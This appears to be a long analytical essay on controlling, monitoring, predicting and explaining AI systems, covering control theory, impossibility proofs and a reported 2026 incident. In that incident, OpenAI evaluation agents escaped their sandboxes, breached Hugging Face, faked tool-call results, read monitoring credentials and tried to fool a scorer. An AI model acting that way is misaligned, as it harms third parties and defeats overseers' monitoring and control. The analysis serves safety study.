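To study control in these machines, engineers add a *supervisor*, which watches the visible events and can disable only the events that the engineer has marked as controllable. It can't force an event to happen. The arrival of an invoice is uncontrollable because suppliers decide when to send invoices. A bank transfer is controllable if the firm can lock the connection.

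Let *L* be the set of all histories the machine can produce, *K* the set that the engineer wants to permit, and Σᵤ the set of uncontrollable events. Then *K* is controllable if

*K*Σᵤ ∩ *L* ⊆ *K*.

If an uncontrollable event can follow a permitted history, the history that includes that event must also be permitted. Otherwise the machine could leave the permitted set and the supervisor could not prevent it.

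In this setting, a fault can be predictable but not controllable. If we remove the sound branch from the four-state machine and add a separate safe path from the start, the fault always follows *a*, so *a* predicts it perfectly. But if both *a* and the fault are uncontrollable, the supervisor can't prevent either. A firm would be in this position if a certain kind of invoice always made its agent leak bank details through a channel the firm couldn't close.

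In the original machine, by contrast, nobody can predict the fault. If the fault is controllable, the supervisor can disable it without needing to predict it, and the machine takes the sound branch. If the fault is uncontrollable but *a* is controllable, the supervisor can still prevent the fault by disabling *a*, but this also prevents the sound runs.

Control does depend on observation in one respect. According to Yin, a supervisor that produces exactly the permitted behaviour exists only if that behaviour is both controllable and *observable*. Here, unlike in Kalman's work, observable means that the supervisor never has to make different decisions after histories that look the same to it. The payment lock meets this condition because it can read the register. The bank can block any transfer, but approved and unapproved payments look the same to it, so it can only allow them all or block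 them all, neither of which requires observation.

A supervisor can also restrict a machine to make it easier to diagnose or predict. Suppose an agent can pay through two channels, one of which keeps no record. Disabling that channel may make every fault detectable, even though it removes none. Hu and colleagues compute the least restrictive supervisors of a certain kind that achieve this. They also distinguish predictions by the amount of notice given. A machine is *k-prognosable* if an alarm can always be raised *k* visible events before the fault. A machine that is merely predictable may give no notice in this sense, which can be too little for anybody to act on.

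### Requisite variety

The results so far concern what a controller can see and block. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby asked how many different responses it needs. His *law of requisite variety*, from 1956, has a simple counting version. Suppose a controller faces *d* possible disturbances and has *r* responses, and that for any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Then it can't reduce the number of possible outcomes below *d*/*r*.

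The law holds because the regulator has to share *d* disturbances among *r* responses, so it must use some response for at least *d*/*r* of them. By assumption, disturbances that get the same response all end differently. If a firm has 12 kinds of faulty invoice and 3 ways to handle them, it will face at least 4 different results. It would need 12 responses to hold the result constant. In logarithms, the variety of the outcomes is at least the variety of the disturbances minus that of the responses, which is why people summarise the law as "only variety can destroy variety".

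The law requires a controller to be as complex as what it controls only if one response never turns different disturbances into the same outcome. A stop button doesn't meet that condition, because blocking a transfer keeps the money from leaving whatever is wrong with the invoice. The firm can therefore prevent every bad payment with one response, if it accepts losing the good payments too. Handling each invoice well requires a much wider range of responses.

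### Must a good regulator be a model?

Roger Conant and Ashby made a stronger claim in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). They noted that engineers had treated making a model as optional when designing a regulator. Their theorem, they wrote, shows that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system, meaning that the two match part for part. If that were true in the everyday sense of "model", nobody could control an AI system well without understanding it, and controllability would depend on explainability.

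The proof establishes much less. It measures success by the *entropy* of the outcomes, a measure of how unpredictable they are, and counts lower entropy as better. Suppose that in one state of the system the regulator's responses sometimes lead to outcome 1 and sometimes to outcome 2, and that overall these occur 60 and 40 per cent of the time. Their entropy is 0.97 bits. If the regulator changes some of its responses so that the split becomes 70 to 30, the entropy falls to 0.88 bits. Moving towards the more common outcome in this way always lowers the entropy, so the best regulator produces only one outcome in each state. Several responses may lead to that outcome, but the simplest regulator always uses the same one, so its response is a function of the system's state.

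That function is the "model", and it can be very crude. A thermostat turns every possible temperature into "on" or "off". The payment lock sorts transfers into approved and unapproved, and contains nothing about how the agent decides to pay. If one response is best in every state, the simplest regulator always gives that response, whatever the state. Because many states can share a response, the state generally can't be recovered from the response, so "isomorphic" is too strong a word for the match between them.

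The measure of success also depends only on the entropy of outcomes. An agent that leaves every invoice unpaid has outcomes with zero entropy, so it counts as perfectly regulated. An engineer has to specify separately which outcomes are wanted.

johnswentworth (2023), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that the title claim is simply false if a model is something the regulator builds from information about the system. On his reading, the proof shows only that the best regulator without needless randomness *behaves like* one that first works out the system's state and then responds to it. It need not do so internally. He offers a modified theorem with a condition under which the regulator really must build a model inside itself. The mathematician John Baez has also questioned whether the original paper proves what it set out to prove. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good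 Regulator Theorem* reports that its author looked for an account of the theorem in control theory textbooks and found none, although the search was not exhaustive.

In 2025 Jonathan Richens and colleagues similarly argued that an AI agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals, in an environment it can fully observe, must encode a predictive model of that environment. This doesn't imply that people need a model of the agent to control it, or that they could read the agent's model of its environment.

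### How far the proofs apply to AI

Most of these results assume that someone has written down a full description of the machine. A language model running on a computer with limited memory is a finite machine too, but it is far too large to write down. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different texts of 1,000 tokens, and the model may respond differently to each. Testing it with a twin plant would mean searching pairs of these texts. Kalman's rank tests also require the machine to be linear, and a language model is highly nonlinear.

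Classical runtime monitoring doesn't need a description of the machine. As Bollig explains, it treats the machine as a black box that might produce any sequence of events at all. Making the same assumption about the payment agent shows how much the other results depend on knowing the machine:

- The rule against unapproved payments is still monitorable, provided that the monitor can see payments and approvals.
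- No hidden fault is diagnosable, since whatever the observer sees could also have happened without the fault.
- No fault is predictable, since a run without one always remains possible.
- The payment lock still works, because it doesn't depend on the model.

A firm can therefore prove useful things about the software around a model while knowing almost nothing about the model. To guarantee diagnosis or prediction, it would have to rule out some of the model's possible behaviour, and tests can suggest that a behaviour is unlikely without ruling it out. Random sampling of tokens also leaves many unlikely outputs possible, so forecasts for AI systems are given as probabilities, whereas a single exception disproves predictability in the engineering sense.

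The theory also assumes that the machine stays the same, but developers may replace a model every few months. And it assumes that the machine behaves the same whether or not anyone is watching, which evaluation awareness puts in doubt. An engineer could model "the monitor is on" as an event that changes the machine's behaviour, but she would then need to know how the machine behaves with the monitor off, which she can't observe.

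Explainability has no standard counterpart in this theory. The closest is diagnosis, in which engineers infer which kind of fault occurred, but only from the kinds they defined when they described the machine. In the four-state machine, an observer who sees *b* can conclude that the hidden fault happened, but the diagram doesn't show why the machine took that branch. With a pump, the engineer can usually supply the reason because she knows which valve the fault represents. No one has written such a description of the payment agent's model, so the firm has to look for causes by experiment.

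## How each can fail while the others hold

Engineers can prove that a machine with four states has one of the properties and lacks another, but people rarely have to oversee machines that small. In larger systems, one failure often leads to others. Still, some things people use every day come close to failing in only one of the four ways.

### Four nearly isolated failures

Suppose the firm uses a short program to pick 20 of its 2,000 invoices for audit each month. The program takes its random numbers from electrical noise, runs on a computer with no network connection, and only prints a list. Nobody can predict whether it will pick invoice 814, beyond giving it a 1 per cent chance. This is deliberate, because a clerk who could foresee the list could hide a bad payment. But the manager can read the list as it prints, a programmer can explain every line of the code, and either of them can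 turn the program off or add an invoice by hand.

The program picked invoice 814 and not 815 because the generator produced 814. That explains the choice, though there may be no further reason to find. Explanation fails here only by a standard that leaves every random event unexplained. The unpredictability is also limited to individual invoices. If 600 of the 2,000 invoices come from abroad, the manager can expect the list to include between 2 and 10 of them more than 95 per cent of the time.

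A car's airbag inflator, a sealed metal can of propellant, is a case where only monitoring fails. Engineers understand the chemistry and test-fire samples from each batch, and in many cars someone can switch the passenger airbag off. But the driver can't check the propellant in her own car, and the dashboard warning light tests the wiring, not the contents of the can.

The inflators are predictable only in the sense that engineers know the failure rate. They don't know for certain which inflators will fail, or when, so they still need to look inside.

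The airbag inflator also lacks only monitorability for as long as its tests still describe it. The propellant in many inflators made by the Japanese company Takata slowly degraded in heat and humidity, and some inflators burst and threw metal at people in the car. Carmakers recalled tens of millions of vehicles, partly by age and climate, because they had no easy way to see which inflators were dangerous. Takata had also falsified test reports, so the original evidence was weaker than carmakers believed. Nothing in the cars could show that the inflators no longer behaved as predicted, so this was discovered only through accidents. An AI model that runs without logs has the same weakness, and its tests may go out of date much faster.

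A weather model can be predictable, monitorable and controllable without being explainable. In 2023 Remi Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that GraphCast, a neural network trained on about four decades of weather data, beat the leading conventional system on about 90 per cent of 1,380 measures. The conventional system solves equations from physics, but nobody can read GraphCast's weights as a theory of the weather. Meteorologists can still estimate the size of its errors from its record, check each forecast against the weather that follows, and switch back to the conventional system at any time. Doctors similarly relied on aspirin before anyone knew how it worked.

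The record is less helpful for weather it doesn't contain. In 2025, Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues removed the strongest hurricanes, categories 3 to 5, from the training data of a similar AI model. The model then failed to forecast category 5 storms, underestimating their strength. The lack of an explanation matters little to meteorologists in an ordinary week, but in a record-breaking storm they may lose predictability as well.

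When a developer releases an *open-weight model*, whose weights anyone can download, it loses most monitoring as well as control. The developer can't recall the model, and the copies run on private computers. Researchers can study the original version for years and can still explain and forecast its behavior, but they can't do the same for copies that users have retrained until the published studies no longer apply.

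Researchers could predict, monitor and explain how the computer worm Conficker received commands, but they had only limited control over it. The worm infected millions of Windows machines from late 2008. Infected machines checked for commands at a list of internet addresses that changed every day. The worm generated the list from the date, so researchers who had analysed its code could work out the addresses in advance. They registered many of them and counted the machines that connected. But they couldn't command the worm to delete itself, because it accepted only commands signed with its creators' secret key. Taking over addresses made it harder for the creators to send commands, which restricted the worm without stopping it. The researchers also couldn't predict what the creators would do next.

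### Three claims that one property needs another

These cases show that a system can have some of these properties without the others, but some researchers believe that control, at least, requires the other three. Whether they are right depends on the kind of control.

| Claim | Restricting | Interrupting | Fine steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control requires prediction | Only of which harms to block | Only that the stop will work and do no harm itself | Yes, unless mistakes are cheap |
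| Control requires monitoring | Only of the facts the restriction uses, and of whether it still holds | Yes, unless the stop is automatic | Yes, in practice |
| Reliable monitoring requires explanation | No, if a program can check the rule | Usually not | Often |

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* quotes a 2023 paper by Beck and colleagues for the claim that "predictability is a prerequisite for effective human control of artificial intelligence". A natural way to fill in the argument is this:

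- To control a system is to choose an action for the effect it will have on the system.
- Nobody can choose an action for its effect without foreseeing that effect.
- So nobody can control a system without predicting it.

Both premises are plausible, but they support a weaker conclusion. The manager has to foresee the effect of her own action, which she can often do without foreseeing what the agent would otherwise have done. The lock on the bank connection blocks unapproved transfers whether the agent attempts one a year or a thousand. She does need to foresee what kinds of harm are possible, because nobody could have built the lock without first thinking of unapproved payments as a harm.

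To interrupt the agent, she has to know that cancelling its bank credentials will stop the payments, and that stopping halfway won't make things worse. If the agent has paid for a shipment but not yet arranged to collect it, it may be better to let it run for another minute. She doesn't need to know in advance when it will go wrong, as long as she finds out in time.

The claim is strongest for steering, but even there people can sometimes replace prediction with trial and error, as in the GenCtrl experiments. This works when a bad attempt does no harm. When each attempt is an irreversible payment, the manager has to know how the agent will respond before instructing it. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* also describes a demanding kind of control, in which people can stop or correct a system at any time to keep it within its operating conditions. To do that, someone has to know when the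 system is about to leave those conditions.

Control does not always require monitoring the agent. The lock has to read the register, but it works without anyone watching the agent. A timer that shuts the agent down every evening needs no information about it. But to stop the agent because it is misbehaving, people have to detect the misbehaviour, and to steer it, they have to see how far it is from where they want it. Someone should also check the restriction from time to time, because a lock that the agent has found a way round looks the same to the firm as one that works.

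People can judge whether a warning sign is reliable from its track record, without knowing why it accompanies misbehaviour. If the manager finds that a certain warning has been right 95 times in 100, she has good reason to act on it. But that record may no longer apply when conditions change. Once foreign suppliers buy better scanners, for example, a foreign invoice will no longer be a sign of a breach, and only a manager who knew that blurred scans were behind the breaches would have seen this coming.

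People can usually justify interrupting a system if the alarm is probably real. An explanation matters more when they want to correct or steer the system, because a fix aimed at the wrong cause may do nothing.

Speed makes interruption harder. If a system takes *r* actions an hour, and people need *d* hours to notice a fault and *s* hours to stop the system, it takes *r*(*d* + *s*) more actions before it stops. The payment agent handles about three invoices an hour, so a one-hour delay allows about three more payments. A thousand agents that each act every ten seconds would take 360,000 actions in the same hour. At that speed, people have to stop the system before they look for an explanation, or let a program decide whether to stop it.

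Speed matters less for a restriction, because a program can check every action as quickly as the agent takes it. Scale is a bigger threat. If each attempt to get round a restriction has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a gap, an agent that makes 100 attempts has about a 1 per cent chance of success. If a thousand agents each make 100 independent attempts, at least one will almost certainly succeed, and if the agents can communicate, the successful one can tell the rest. A monitor also raises more false alarms when it watches more agents.

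### When one cause weakens several properties

Logical independence doesn't stop two properties from failing together. Suppose a developer relies on a test before release, a monitor during use and a review of transcripts afterwards, and each misses a certain kind of misbehaviour 10 per cent of the time. If the misses are independent, all three miss it once in 1,000 cases. Now suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the model does the relevant reasoning without writing it down, and that none of the three safeguards can work without that text. The chance that all of them miss becomes

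0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051,

which is about 51 times as high. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*.

Developers have reason to worry about this cause, because recent models can do more without readable reasoning than earlier ones could. If the reasoning disappears from the text, the monitor loses its most informative evidence. Forecasters lose a way to notice that a model has recognised a test, and investigators lose much of their evidence about motive. Control suffers less directly, because the people on duty have less evidence to justify a stop. The payment lock and a comparison of payments with the register would work as before. The damage depends on how many of a developer's safeguards rely on the readable reasoning.

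Access to computers can also cause several of these failures at once. An agent that gains administrator rights over the machines it runs on may be able to remove its restrictions and alter the records that monitors and investigators use. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI came close enough to this that the case is worth examining for all four problems.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, which tests whether models can exploit known software flaws, to measure the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that it had trained to be persistent. It ran the agents in sandboxes and switched off some of its usual safeguards. Some agents escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives most of the following chronology, with times in UTC.

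| 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes for one another, during training, in a service that supplies software packages, and later reached the internet through it | A team at OpenAI saw some of the messages and some forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the service | A security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
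| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Staff found the break-in, rebuilt the service and resumed the tests |
| 8–10 July | Reached the internet again, started a new message board and found exposed Hugging Face credentials | OpenAI reports no alarm |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off access |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face announced the intrusion |
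| 19 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | An alarm sounded at 12:03, and staff began to stop the runs at 17:37 |
| 20–21 July | | OpenAI connected its agents with the intrusion, told Hugging Face and then told the public |
| 23–29 July | | OpenAI shut down the research model and its relatives |

People had foreseen this kind of event, but not this particular one. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) notes that the attack matched a scenario the industry had been forecasting, and OpenAI had built its sandboxes partly to prevent unauthorised network activity. But one of the outside investigators titled a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

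By 7 July OpenAI had enough evidence for a much better forecast. Agents in the same evaluation had already broken into the same service, so another attempt was likely, even if nobody could have named the target. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. There may also have been signs OpenAI did not know about, since *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) mentions that independent researchers later found that OpenAI's agents had attacked another software service, RubyGems, in May.

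The agents were fairly monitorable, in that their activity was well recorded and their reasoning was often explicit, but hardly anybody was monitoring them. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, and their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' reasoning, and on more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. One agent noted in its reasoning that the user had authorised only the target server and not Hugging Face's systems. This kind of evidence was available as the events happened, but OpenAI had concentrated its chain-of-thought monitoring on internal coding work and not on research runs like these.

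OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, given how openly the agents reasoned, but the company improved its detection of such behaviour with hindsight. It gives no figure for false alarms, and checking the claim was outside the investigators' remit.

Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had faked the results of some tool calls in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, apparently as small tests of a technique. The agents seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning. OpenAI, however, says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors finally see. If Wijk and colleagues are right, an overseer can't always assume that the record of an agent's actions is more reliable than its reasoning.

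Investigators could explain much of the agents' motive. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the permitted way, and they worked out how to produce the right answers anyway within four hours, according to Greenblatt's own summary (2026). However, they believed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating, so they tried to learn how to fool it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly a search for clues about the scorer. OpenAI was not running any such check, and the agents could simply have submitted their answers.

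OpenAI's report puts more weight on the search for solutions, but the two accounts are partly compatible. When Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and 89 in solutions or in transcripts of earlier runs. The scorer seemed to be the main motive in about 60 per cent of cases, and solutions or transcripts in about 30 per cent. The researchers did not have time to check these classifications in detail. Neither account suggests that the agents wanted to cause damage. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

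The cause of these tendencies is harder to establish. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. It also found that agents probed their surroundings more and more during one of the research model's training runs, and that training sometimes rewarded them for it. Those rewards are a likely cause, but OpenAI does not report training a model without them to see whether the behaviour disappears. In early experiments, agents were more than 100 times less likely to break into outside systems when OpenAI gave them the instructions and software it uses for customers. This shows that the setting mattered, but not where the tendency came from. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and assess whether the planned remedies address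 its causes, which could take weeks or months.

The scale of the incident also limited the explanation. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so Wijk and colleagues had to leave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found no case of the model lying to them, but could not rule it out. This is another possible common cause, since a tendency that led the model to help other agents during the attack could also have biased its account of them.

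Hugging Face ended the intrusion without most of this knowledge. It detected the attack with the help of language models that sort security alerts, and used another model to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. When it published its account on 16 July, it still didn't know which model was behind the attack. This is good evidence that people can interrupt a system without being able to explain its behaviour, if they detect it and control something it needs.

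By then most of the agents had stopped. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of them stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the analysis had identified as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but they suspect that some outside process ended the runs. If so, that interruption weakened the attack more than anything else did, though nobody is known to have intended it to.

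The security expert Bruce Schneier asks in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) how the incident differs from the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped from its laboratory. The two differ greatly in controllability. Robert Morris could not call back his worm once it was spreading through other people's computers. OpenAI's agents depended on models that ran on OpenAI's machines, so the company could interrupt them throughout, even though the sandbox had failed to restrict them and many ignored an instruction to use only the permitted method. OpenAI interrupted them more than eight days after the first breach of Hugging Face, once an alarm about a different break-in had led staff to the runs.

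Stopping the original agents would not have been enough, because on 19 July agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to the package service. Agents that day also read secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, so a single break-in had begun to threaten the monitoring as well as the restrictions.

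OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors find worrying activity, and expects them to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The pause would then come about an hour after the finding. In July the agents took just under 13 hours to get from their first commands on a single Hugging Face machine to administrator access across several groups of machines. A pause within an hour would have been quick enough then, but faster agents would leave less time.

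## Whether impossibility proofs rule any of them out

OpenAI can aim to pause worrying work within an hour, but it can't guarantee that this will be quick enough. Some researchers argue that guarantees about advanced AI are mathematically impossible. Their arguments draw on two theorems about ordinary computer programs.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever on that input. Suppose someone claims that a program D can do this. A critic can then write a program G that runs D on G itself, then runs forever if D outputs "it stops" and stops if D outputs "it runs forever". D is wrong about G either way, so no program can be right about all programs. Computer scientists call this question the *halting problem*, and they call a question *undecidable*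 if no single procedure always answers it correctly in finite time.

If a program eventually stops, running it for long enough will confirm that. But a program that is still running after a year may stop later or run forever.

In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to any property that some programs have and others lack, provided that it depends on a program's behaviour and not on how the program is written. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives "has at most 100 states" as a property of a program's description, which a computer can check. Rice's theorem concerns the results a program returns, but a program can do harm without returning a result. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, therefore prove a version for the actions a program performs. It implies that no procedure can tell, for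 every possible payment program, whether the program will ever make an unapproved payment.

Even a short program can be impossible to certify at present. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden act if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have been trying to prove since 1742, is that no such number exists. The program is safe if and only if the conjecture is true, so nobody yet knows whether it is safe, although anyone can read its few lines and it ran for a million steps without incident.

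### The containment argument

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, apply these theorems to superintelligence, a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than any human. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A control program has to decide, for any program and any state of the world, whether running the program would harm people. It must block the program if so and allow it if not.
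2. Take any computation, and write a program that runs it in isolation and then, if it finishes, harms people. This program is harmful exactly if the computation stops.
3. A control program that always judged harm correctly would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.
4. A superintelligent machine could run any program, would take the state of the world as its input, and could perform at least one harmful act.
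5. So nobody can compute whether to contain it.

The proof that no control program can judge every program correctly is sound, but applying it to one machine requires a further assumption. If a machine carried out every program it was given, harmful acts included, the question of whether it would cause harm would amount to the same question about all programs, and would be just as undecidable. But a machine that can run any program may still be unable to carry out some harmful acts. The firm's laptops can run any program that fits in their memory, but none can get an unapproved transfer past the lock on the bank connection. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs without formal guarantees and are confident, for practical purposes, that nothing terrible will happen. They doubt that this confidence can extend to a superintelligence.

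The argument also sets a strict standard for control by requiring the control program to allow every harmless run. A sealed box that lets nothing out would prevent harm but fail this standard. Complete isolation gives up the machine's benefits, but a control program could instead block only some harmless runs. Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper can meet all its obligations if it has a checkable list that includes every program it must allow and none that it must refuse. It may turn away other safe programs. Linux has a gatekeeper of this kind for small programs that extend its core. It admits only those it can prove safe, so it rejects some harmless ones.

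Finally, the control program has to judge a program before it runs. Amer and colleagues compare this kind of guard with a monitor that sees each action just before it happens and can stop it. No guard can always tell from a program's text whether the program will perform an action on a forbidden list, but the monitor can block every such action without stopping any program that keeps to the rules. The payment lock works this way. The containment proof itself relies on something similar when it treats the first computation as harmless because it runs in isolation.

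A monitor of this kind needs a list of the harmful actions and must be able to see and stop every one. It loses its advantage if the harm lies in what the agent delivers. For example, if the agent writes a program and e-mails it to a supplier, the monitor has to judge whether the program is harmful before the e-mail is sent, so Rice's theorem applies again.

### From all programs to a chosen one

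A designer has to judge only the AI system she intends to use, not every possible one. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proves that no procedure can decide whether an *arbitrary* AI model always satisfies a given test of its outputs. The paper also points out that developers can start with parts proved to satisfy the test and combine them in ways that preserve this. Developers could build infinitely many systems this way, each with a proof.

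Another design by Melo and colleagues tests every output and replaces any that fails with a harmless standard answer. This guarantees that the system passes the test, but only people can make sure that the test is the right one. The researchers regard writing the test as the main practical difficulty.

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of containment with a mathematical contest that asks how much a very simple machine with a given number of states can write before it stops. The general question is undecidable, so no single method will work for machines of every size, but particular cases can still be solved. In 2016 about 40 machines with five states had still not been analysed successfully. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof.

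Alfonseca and colleagues reply that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that a superintelligence able to help with epidemics or climate change would need to be much more general. This is a good reason to expect more general programs to be harder to verify, and nobody has yet built a leading language model out of verified parts. But it is a judgement about engineering and does not follow from the halting problem.

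Existing language models also differ from the programs in these theorems because their input length is limited. A network with a fixed number of layers always finishes its computation, and an input of *L* bits can take only 2ᴸ values, so the question is decidable by testing every input. There are far too many inputs to do this in practice. Even 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 allow about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ inputs, and a computer that had tested a billion billion inputs a second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10³⁶.

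Turning the model into an agent can bring undecidability back, because the software around the model may call it an unlimited number of times. Melo and colleagues therefore recommend capping the number of steps. Pérez-Acle shows that if a program may run for at most *T* steps, a checker can always get the right answer by running the program for *T* steps in a sandbox. But no checker that is always right can be much faster on every program, because a program can run a faster checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts before its time runs out. A quick check made in advance must therefore sometimes be wrong or give no answer.

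Pérez-Acle also measured how often this difficulty arises by chance, using 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6 per cent of them were unsafe. Among the longest programs, watching for 8 steps missed 30 per cent of the unsafe ones, but watching for 128 steps missed none. These rates don't carry over to AI agents, because random programs are a poor model of them, but the results suggest that the hard cases are rare unless somebody designs them.

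### Predicting a smarter system

Roman Yampolskiy has made separate arguments about prediction, explanation and control. In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), he argues that nobody can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. If a person could, she could make the same decisions herself, which would make her as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

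At most, the argument shows that nobody can predict all of the system's decisions. Someone could still predict 99 per cent of them, or all those that affect safety. The argument also assumes that the forecaster works without help. If she runs a copy of the system on the same input, with the same random choices, she can predict its decision without being any smarter. If she and the copy together count as being as smart as the system, the contradiction disappears. Her practical problems are the cost of running the copy and the difficulty of knowing the input in advance.

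People can also predict an outcome without predicting the decisions that lead to it. For example, they can expect a chess engine to win without knowing which moves it will make. Yampolskiy accepts this and agrees that statistical forecasts can do better than chance. He also cites work by Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, who found that some processes are predictable in outline even though people can learn their exact course only by running them.

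He has a better argument about side effects. There are many routes to any goal, and he thinks most of them are unsafe. The finance manager can still make a separate forecast about each side effect she cares about, such as unapproved payments, but the ones she hasn't thought of remain a problem, whether or not the system is smarter than she is.

### Complete explanations

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues that some decisions of advanced systems will have no explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. He imagines a neural network that uses a hundred facts about an applicant to decide whether to grant a mortgage. An explanation that included all hundred facts and the network's weights would be accurate but useless. One that named only the two most important facts would be easy to understand but would ignore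 the other 98, which also contributed.

He supports this with a theorem about compression. There are 1,024 strings of ten binary digits but only 1,023 shorter strings, counting the empty one. So no method can shorten every ten-digit string without giving two of them the same code. If an explanation is a compressed copy of the decision and everything behind it, some decisions have no explanation shorter than the original.

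The theorem is correct, but it shows only that some strings resist compression, not that a particular mortgage decision does. An explanation also doesn't have to let its reader reconstruct the whole network. Suppose the bank reruns a rejected application with £5,000 less debt and nothing else changed, and the network approves it. The explanation "You would have been approved with £5,000 less debt" is then short and accurate, though incomplete. It would become inaccurate if the bank presented the debt as the whole reason.

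Some explanations may still be beyond any human, as Yampolskiy also argues. A chess program might justify giving up its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in twelve moves, but a similar proof in another field could be too long for anyone to read. A computer can check such a proof and establish that the decision was right, but people still wouldn't understand the decision. That will sometimes be enough for safety, but probably not if the aim is to learn what an agent will do in a new job.

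A developer could also restrict a system to decisions that people can follow. Yampolskiy discourages this because the system would then make worse decisions. That is a real drawback, but a firm might gladly accept it in a system that pays invoices. He concedes that simple programs, such as one that plays noughts and crosses, are fully explainable, so the question is how complex a system can be and still be usefully explained.

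### The order to disobey

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, tries to show that people cannot have complete control and complete safety together. He distinguishes four kinds of control by how a self-driving car might respond to a passenger who wants it to stop:

- Under *explicit* control, it stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Under *implicit* control, it stops at the first safe place.
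- Under *aligned* control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop.
- Under *delegated* control, it doesn't wait for an order, and takes the passenger to a gym because it judges that exercise would do him good.

His argument against explicit control rests on the order "Disobey!" If the machine obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has done what the order required. So no machine can obey every order.

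This is true, but it follows from the order itself and would apply equally to a soldier or a dog. No behaviour would count as carrying out the order, so the person who gives it loses no control that she could have had. She can still steer or stop the machine. The payment lock doesn't take orders in sentences, and cutting off the agent's credentials works however the agent interprets "disobey". The example of the car that stops on a motorway is a much better argument against explicit control, because it shows that literal obedience can be dangerous.

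Yampolskiy objects to delegated control because the machine would be in charge and might act on values that people today don't share. He treats implicit and aligned control as compromises that guarantee neither safety nor control. That seems fair if a guarantee means certainty, but a compromise may still be worth having without one. He accepts that such a system could be very beneficial with only limited risk.

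Haider repeats the "disobey" argument in *The Impossibility of AI Containment* and makes the standard explicit. Complete control means predicting everything an AI does and ensuring that it meets safety requirements in every possible scenario. Haider argues that this standard is unattainable, and no aircraft meets it either. He recommends managing risk and accepting a small error rate, which is what engineers usually do.

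The same paper raises a harder problem about AI systems that design their successors. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove that everything it proves is true. An AI that acts only on what it can prove therefore can't approve a successor just because the successor follows the same policy. It might still prove something narrower, such as that the successor cannot bypass the payment lock.

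### When a small failure rate is too high

Yampolskiy argues that even if complete safety is impossible, very good odds are not enough where human extinction is possible, because in such cases "there is no such thing as partial safety". This argument has some force because small annual risks add up. If a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance of at least one in a century is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 per cent. A catastrophe that leaves no survivors also leaves nobody to learn from it and improve the system.

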